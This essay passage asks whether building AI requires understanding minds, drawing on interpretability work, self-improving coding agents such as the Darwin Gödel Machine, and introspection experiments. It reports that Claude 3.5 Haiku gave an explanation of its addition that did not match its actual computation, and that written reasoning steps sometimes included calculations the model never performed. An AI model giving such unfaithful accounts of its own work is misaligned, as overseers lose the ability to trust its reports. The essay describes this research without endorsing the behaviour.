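A better defence of Yudkowsky is that people who understood their own minds could perhaps build a system as capable as a language model much more cheaply. Language models are built mostly by a training procedure that starts with no understanding of language and so needs enormous amounts of text and computing power. A child learns to speak from far fewer words. This defence may well be right, but it would show only that ignorance makes AI more expensive, which is a much weaker claim than that ignorance is the main obstacle to building it.

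An early commenter on the parable gave a separate reason to understand how AI works. The commenter compared building AI to shooting at the apple on the head of William Tell's son, where a near miss could be worse than not shooting. On this view, builders may need to know how a system works to make it safe, even if they can make it capable without knowing.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

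*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) later examined how a real language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, does addition. Single neurons in such a network often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million units called features, many of which each respond to a single recognisable idea. The researchers then traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer.

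When the model adds 36 and 59, two routes through the network work at the same time:

1. On the approximate route, some features respond to a first number near 36 and a second near 60. They activate a feature for a total of about 92.
2. On the exact route, other features respond only to the last digits, 6 and 9. They activate a feature for a total that ends in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model gives that answer.

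The exact route uses something like the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. The approximate route is unlike anything in the method they learn at school, and the network does not carry a one from the units to the tens.

The features for "6 plus 9" turned up in unexpected places. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can predict the volume's year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the features help produce the answer and don't merely accompany it.

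When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the network as it produced the 95 in this longer exchange and found the same two routes as before. Training did not force the model's explanations to match its methods. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, whereas it learned to add through the adjustment of its weights.

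This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found among shoppers, who gave the reasons an outsider would have given. Other tests on Claude models had mixed results. Anthropic found that the steps a model wrote down matched what was happening inside it when a problem required the square root of 0.64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the written steps sometimes included a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model.

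*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that language models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and add them much as one adds angles on a clock. For last digits, this could work like a clock with ten hours, spaced 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. The height on the helix could keep track of roughly how large the number is. This account and the one with two routes may describe the same process in different terms.

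Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that the model Llama 3.1 8B also uses its mechanism for addition in problems about other subjects. To work out which month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts the result back to a month, February.

This analysis took a great deal of effort, even though people have understood addition for centuries. Anthropic said that analysing even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had a large advantage over anyone studying an unfamiliar ability, because they already knew what addition is and could recognise a feature for "ends in 5" when they saw one.

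### Mistakes in long sums

A method that nobody designed can fail unexpectedly. Bie and colleagues at Google asked several models to add pairs of random numbers from one to a hundred digits long, with a hundred problems at each length. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in 2025 but now have successors. Unless they could run code, all the models became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Most made a noticeable number of errors even at 20 digits.

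Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 plus 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For example, it might answer 39 for 10 plus 19. Together these errors accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

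The misalignment of digits seems to come partly from how models divide text into tokens. GPT-5 receives long numbers in groups of three digits, starting from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that none were left over.

Carrying errors looked more like bad luck. If a problem has *n* columns that add up to 9 or 10, and the model gets each of them wrong with probability *p*, then its chance of making no such error is

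$$(1-p)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per column and 20 such columns, the model would complete the whole sum without an error about 82% of the time. This simple formula fit the results fairly well.

A cheap calculator makes neither kind of mistake, because its designers knew the rule for addition and built it in. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well when it could write and run a short program. Its few remaining errors came from not using the program or from miscopying its answer. An algorithm that people understand therefore still has a clear advantage, since it gives exact results at any length with very little computation. But the same models could do mathematics far beyond any calculator, for which nobody had an equally good rule to build in.

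Bie and colleagues think further training or tool use could probably fix the problem with addition. But they worry that developers cannot fully anticipate such weaknesses, and that correcting them one at a time as they appear is unlikely to produce a reliable general system.

### What neuroscience contributed

A defender of the necessity claim can point out that these systems are called *neural* networks because McCulloch and Pitts based their units on nerve cells. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* traces the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early learning network, to their work and to the psychologist Donald Hebb's work on the brain. It also notes that psychologists and computer scientists developed backpropagation together.

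Convolutional networks are the best example of an idea borrowed from research on vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the scene, and that others respond to the same edge across a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun based convolutional networks on this arrangement. Early layers detect simple patterns in small patches of a picture, and later layers combine them into larger ones. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) argues that the deep learning revolution "descends from this lineage". It also mentions reinforcement learning, which has a parallel in the brain's dopamine system, and the attention layers of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

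Some of these examples are weaker than others. *NeuroAI and Beyond* itself says that Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto worked out their learning signal independently of the dopamine research. According to *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, a 2026 review, reinforcement learning grew out of control theory and the link with dopamine came later. The review also denies that researchers derived attention layers from brain circuits, and it partly credits signal processing for convolutional networks. Those networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, but brains have no known way of copying connection strengths from one place to another.

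The model of the neuron that AI borrowed from neuroscience was not very accurate either. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that McCulloch and Pitts' scheme is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. It was still widely influential. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that when von Neumann outlined the modern digital computer in 1945, he cited only McCulloch and Pitts' paper. Ordinary computers therefore share some ancestry with neural networks, yet few people would say that ordinary computing depends on knowledge of the brain. The same article describes transformers as strikingly unlike brains, with no internal sense of time.

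The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman (2024) reviews the history in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain* and finds that, although the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. *The promise of NeuroAI*, a blog post that agrees with him, says engineers usually solve a problem first and neuroscientists then use the solution to form theories about the brain. A recent example is *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025), which covers five topics in AI research, including attention, from which brain scientists could learn. *Brain-AI convergence* describes several parallels between transformers and the cortex, such as learning from errors in prediction.

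Other researchers expect neuroscience to matter more in future. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that understanding how brains compute will set off the next revolution in AI. The paper's 27 authors include LeCun and Konrad Kording, who had helped to show how little neuroscience's usual methods reveal about a microprocessor. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* explains what AI might gain, above all the ability to learn from less data and use less energy. Language models do fall short in both respects, and the brain shows that a system can do better. But models have improved enormously since 2023 without a revolution of this kind.

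The AI researcher Zhi-Hua Zhou gave probably the fairest summary of the relationship between neuroscience and AI in a conversation published as *Inspired, but not mimicking*. He said that neuroscience offers "directional inspirations" about what to try, but researchers usually have to turn to mathematics and engineering to find out how. If the necessity claim requires only a little self-understanding somewhere in a machine's history, neural networks may satisfy it, though nobody can know whether engineers would have invented them without the example of nerve cells. Read that way, the claim gives very little support to the idea that ignorance of our minds is what has made AI hard. People had the simplified neuron in 1943 and the map of the visual cortex by the 1960s, yet AI stayed hard for decades afterwards.

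### What people's writing contributed

Language models draw on human thought far more through text than through neuroscience. Nearly everything in the original training data is something a person thought and wrote down. The 2023 forum post suggests this may be why the method works, since a civilisation keeps most of its knowledge, including its rules for reasoning well, in language. It also fits Humphrys's view that much of our intelligence is outside our heads.

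Most of this text records what minds produce, not how they produce it. A novel doesn't explain how its author thought of each sentence. A letter may show that its writer remembered a friend's birthday, but it doesn't explain how memory works. Training requires only the product, just as the soybean program learned from the pathologists' diagnoses.

Some writing does describe thinking. Textbooks work through examples, mathematicians publish proofs, and people on forums explain how they found a fault in a program. Language models learn from these too, and they often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. So people's partial insight into their own thinking has been of some use to AI, perhaps considerable use. But it was a small part of a very large body of text, and no engineer had to collect it from experts or check its accuracy. The training data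 also included the schoolbook explanation of carrying, which Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to repeat while adding in a different way.

That result also bears on Autor and Susskind's disagreement over whether learning machines uncover the rules that people follow or find other ones. For two-digit addition, the result supports Susskind. The model memorised single-digit sums, as people do, but it combined them with a rough estimate, which is not the method schools teach. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for writing an essay or following an argument, because researchers have not traced in comparable detail how models do these things and don't know how people do them.

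AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules of chess determine who has won, so the program could learn from the results of games against itself. No such rules determine whether a paragraph is clear or a joke is funny, so the builders of language models still depended on people. People could supply billions of examples of writing and say which of two answers they preferred, without knowing how they wrote or judged.

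## AI systems that help to build AI

A language model cannot explain how it works any better than the people who trained it can. But an AI system is in a good position to find out, because its weights and the program that runs them are computer files. With access to those files, it can read and copy them, change a weight, and run the result. No person can do this with their own brain, so an AI system comes much closer than any human to having a complete physical description of itself.

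Any computer can copy an AI system by duplicating a file, but improving one is harder. In 1982 Minsky predicted that machines would eventually improve themselves. He thought programmers could enable a machine to examine its own mechanisms as they worked, which would make it more self-aware than people are. A program might be too slow to examine itself as it ran, but it could keep records and study them afterwards.

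Minsky thought the real obstacle was that no program yet had enough common sense to understand even the simple problem-solving programs of the day. He expected "no special problem" in giving machines the insight to understand, change and improve themselves once they were smart enough to understand such programs, though he warned that doing so might be unwise.

Minsky forecast that a machine would need considerable intelligence before it could make sense of itself, even if it could see all its parts. This reverses the usual argument, in which self-understanding comes first and makes intelligence easy to build. He also suspected that self-understanding would become useful once a machine was intelligent enough to achieve it. A machine solving new kinds of problems may need to know how it already solves easier ones, and a robot on a long mission should know which tasks are beyond it.

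### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical machine that starts with an exact description of itself. Part of its program deals with the outside world, using any ordinary method. The rest searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial program and rewards, and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. Like von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, it can contain its own description without an endless regress.

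The machine's goal is to maximise its expected future reward, or utility:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here *r(τ)* is the reward at time *τ*, the sum runs from the present moment *t* to the end of the machine's life *T*, and *E* means the average over the possible futures. The machine improves itself as follows:

1. It generates a possible rewrite of its own code.
2. It tries to prove that making this rewrite now would give a higher *u* than leaving the code as it is.
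3. If it finds a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs. Otherwise it goes on searching.

The proof has to account for the chance that the machine would find a better rewrite later if it left its code alone and kept searching, so the machine does not simply accept the first small improvement it finds. From this, Schmidhuber showed that any rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

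Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help. It also has to ignore rewrites whose proofs would take too long to find. Schmidhuber replied that if nobody can prove a change useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But engineers make unproven improvements all the time by trying a change and seeing whether it works.

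Nobody has made the original design practical. Even a machine with a perfect description of itself would have to search through an enormous number of possible changes, and it could not work out from the description alone which ones are good.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used testing instead of proof to judge whether a change is beneficial. They argued that proof is impossible in practice because a change's effect depends on details that no one can work out in advance. For example, a tool for running tests might help one AI system and confuse another.

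Their system is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and write code. It started with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeated these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions that scored well and have not yet had many offspring, but any version has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own test performance and proposes one new feature.
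3. It adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The researchers ran this for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repair jobs on existing software, the best version solved 50% of the tasks they tested, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

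A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. The original editing tool could only display or replace a whole file, but a later version could show selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Other versions of the system made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

The researchers also tried leaving out parts of the procedure. When the original agent made all the changes and never improved itself, progress soon slowed. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them.

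The Darwin Gödel Machine could read its own code and test records, which gave it some information about itself. But it never changed the weights of the language model that did most of its reasoning, and it had no account of what those weights computed.

Two further results suggest that knowledge of that particular model mattered little. Zhang and colleagues ran the finished agent, unchanged, with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model scored 59.5% on 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% in the original agent. In the Polyglot experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes and OpenAI's o3-mini did the exercises, so one model was improving another's tools.

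Researchers have since extended the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates each version partly by the success of its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

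### Can a model predict itself?

A model that could accurately describe its own workings might save researchers the trouble of analysing its weights. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider could not learn by watching them. They trained a Llama model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second letter of its answer would be. They trained GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, then did the same with the roles reversed. On new sets of tasks, each model predicted itself better than the other model could:

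| | Predicting Llama | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 31.8% | 49.4% |

More training examples did not close the gap. The researchers also trained GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a detail of its own answer by working out the answer internally and then extracting that detail. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would put after "Near the summits of Mount" may work out "Fuji" and reply "u". This would explain why models failed when the answer was long. For example, they could not predict whether a film review they wrote would be favourable.

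If this explanation is right, the model can predict what it would answer but not how it would arrive at the answer. A programmer could learn the same thing by running the model. The advantage also disappeared when models had to predict something more useful, whether a model would change its answer under pressure, such as when a user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did (76.5% to 74.5%).

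*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested models' self-knowledge about grammar by comparing what they said about sentences with the probabilities they gave those sentences. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. Evidence on whether models have special access to their own states is mixed, according to the same overview.

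### Planting a concept in a model's activity

Predicting behaviour is an indirect test of self-knowledge. In experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025, Jack Lindsey changed a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the main procedure:

1. Record the model's internal activity as it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern *v* that represents bread.
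2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
3. While it processes the question and answers, add the pattern to its activity *h* in one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first might have inferred the answer from its own words.

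With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not become more likely to say yes.

Most trials failed, sometimes oddly. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. After a strong injection of "dust", it described a faint speck of dust as though it could see it.

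In a second experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. When he asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the pattern for bread into the model's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and give a reason for it. Its answer evidently depended on that activity as well as on the text.

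Lindsey stressed that this ability is unreliable and may come from a narrow mechanism. Even so, changing the model's internal state changed its report, which distinguishes this ability from Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation of how it added two numbers.

### What the follow-up studies found

According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), at least five groups independently took up Lindsey's question within months. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither model correctly identified more than 14% of the injected concepts at any layer.

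About three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses were usually common, concrete words and did not resemble the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models could detect that something was unusual but had no reliable access to what it was. They compared this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour with plausible guesses.

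Lederman and Mahowald also found that injections made Qwen agree with strange claims. At one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either claim, so the effect does not seem to be only a tendency to say yes, though the difference was clear only in some layers.

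*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how one open model, Gemma, detects injections. By default, some features in its later layers push it towards answering "No". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features, which lets the model answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different early features, and naming the concept mostly involves other parts of the network.

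This mechanism is absent before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the researchers also removed a pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The original model therefore often failed to report disturbances it could have detected, perhaps because its training had taught it to deny having thoughts.

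The wording of the question matters too. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving models information about introspection improved one model's accuracy but reduced another's from 75.2% to 37.9%. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an internal state associated with pain, which changed its behaviour and remained detectable where its answer formed. They could train the model to name this state perfectly, but without that training, only one of their questions produced more reports of it than comparable control conditions did, by 2.2 percentage points.

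### Is it introspection?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model can detect an injection without monitoring its own thoughts. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number became too large. It would be right very often, but few people would say it was introspecting.

Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its internal activity alone. A model that could recognise interference with its network should have distinguished these trials from real injections. But four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They seemed to detect something unusual without identifying its source. The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models from Lindsey's study.

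In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine short sentences, altered its internal activity during one, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to answer the same question from the model's internal activity. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model performed at chance level. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

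Even in an untrained network with random weights, a classifier found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, far above chance. The disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model that learns to report it may not be able to report anything else about its workings. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies components that causally affect whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model says it occurred. The paper interprets this as support for a limited, functional kind of self-monitoring.

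The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report must provide insight into the model's workings and depend on its internal state at the time. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, under which a model introspects only if it learns about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation. They tested this using temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.

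In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Daria Zakharova gives three reasons for denying that current models introspect at all. First, she argues that introspection requires a lasting subject, which a chatbot lacks because a different computer may handle each step of a conversation. Second, a person who introspects cannot be mistaken about *whose* state she is noticing, whereas a model relies on text that could equally describe another system. Third, counting any self-monitoring that guides behaviour as introspection would include many systems that clearly do not introspect.

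Concept injection partly answers the second objection, because the text stays the same while the model's report changes. The other two objections depend on what a self is and how broadly to use the word "introspection". A model could be useful to an engineer without satisfying Zakharova. But even a successful report in Lindsey's experiment only names one concept that a researcher had just injected, so an engineer learns nothing from it about how the model writes a proof or plans a program.

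Some researchers hope to train models to give better reports about themselves. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li describes early experiments in which models learned to explain parts of their own computation more accurately than other models could, especially when trained on few examples. She also points out that training a model to explain itself changes the model, so the explanations it learned from may no longer be correct.

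### How well outsiders can read a network

The alternative is to study the network from outside, and AI systems now help people do this. Researchers had long believed that a single neuron in a trained network often represents several unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped spread this view, argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that it was mostly wrong.

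Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he noticed that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The neuron seems to detect pointed outlines. He thinks many neurons start with one meaning and add related ones during training. For example, a neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

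Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In the newer Qwen3-32B, his preliminary estimate is roughly 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

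These percentages measure different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions against treating them as a direct jump from 1.7% to 90%, though he considers the work important. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. He also points out that knowing what one neuron does may not reveal what it contributes in combination with others.

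Other work supports Cammarata's more modest claim that neurons are useful units to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons could represent a model's computation about as compactly as the artificial features researchers usually train for the purpose. They then used neurons to trace circuits, the connected parts of a network that together produce a particular result.

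Labeling every neuron would still not provide algorithmic understanding, just as mapping every transistor in the 6502 chip did not. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is hopeful about Cammarata's results but says that interpretability remains "very far from being solved". It compares AI to early steam engines, which people built and used before they understood the physics.

Algorithmic understanding should also let people predict the effects of changing a model. Hyperdimensional says that developers currently steer models by prodding them and watching what they do, without really understanding why the prodding did or did not work. Developers can change a model easily, but they often cannot tell beforehand what the change will do.

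### How AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI without this kind of understanding. By late 2026 they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of the research. They can also propose ideas and run experiments, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did on a small scale when it read its test records, suggested a feature, programmed it and tested the result. Cammarata has also used AI tools to interpret neurons, which could eventually give AI systems better knowledge of their own workings.

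The share of code that AI writes does not tell us how much faster research has become. Suppose that AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

As a hypothetical example, if programming takes 40% of a project's time and AI does it ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. Even if programming took no time at all, the factor would be less than 1.7. To go much faster, AI would also have to shorten the other 60%.

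Much of the remaining time may be spent waiting for computers. Zhang and colleagues wanted to extend their method to retraining the language model itself, but left this for future work because it takes so much computing power. Even without retraining, one SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine was expensive and took about two weeks. Most of the new agents it produced received only a short test because a full one cost too much. A better programmer can write the next experiment sooner, but still has to wait for the last one's results.

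Research also takes judgement about which results to trust and which experiments are worth running. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, benchmark scores for every version replaced much of this judgement. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher score would also be better at improving itself, and warned that optimising only for a benchmark could make a system less safe in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. A new research direction has no benchmark score, and its value may become clear only after months of work. Zhang and colleagues thought their system needed so much computing partly because the models of 2025 reasoned less well than human experts. Today's models are much stronger, so they should waste fewer experiments.

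Improving an AI system is therefore still difficult, even for another AI system. A complete physical description of the system helps mainly by making trial and error easy. The Darwin Gödel Machine could make 80 altered copies of its own program, test them and discard the failures, which no person could do with her own mind. This did not require understanding why its language model worked. So far, programming and testing have contributed much more to making AI more capable than knowledge of a network's internal workings has.

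Minsky expected machines to become smart enough to understand themselves and then use that understanding to improve themselves. Today's systems can understand and improve much ordinary software, including the programs that train and run them, but their own weights are harder for them to understand and improve. A system that could read its own weights, explain what they compute and predict the effect of changing them would come close to full self-understanding, and researchers could then see whether this made AI easy for it to build.
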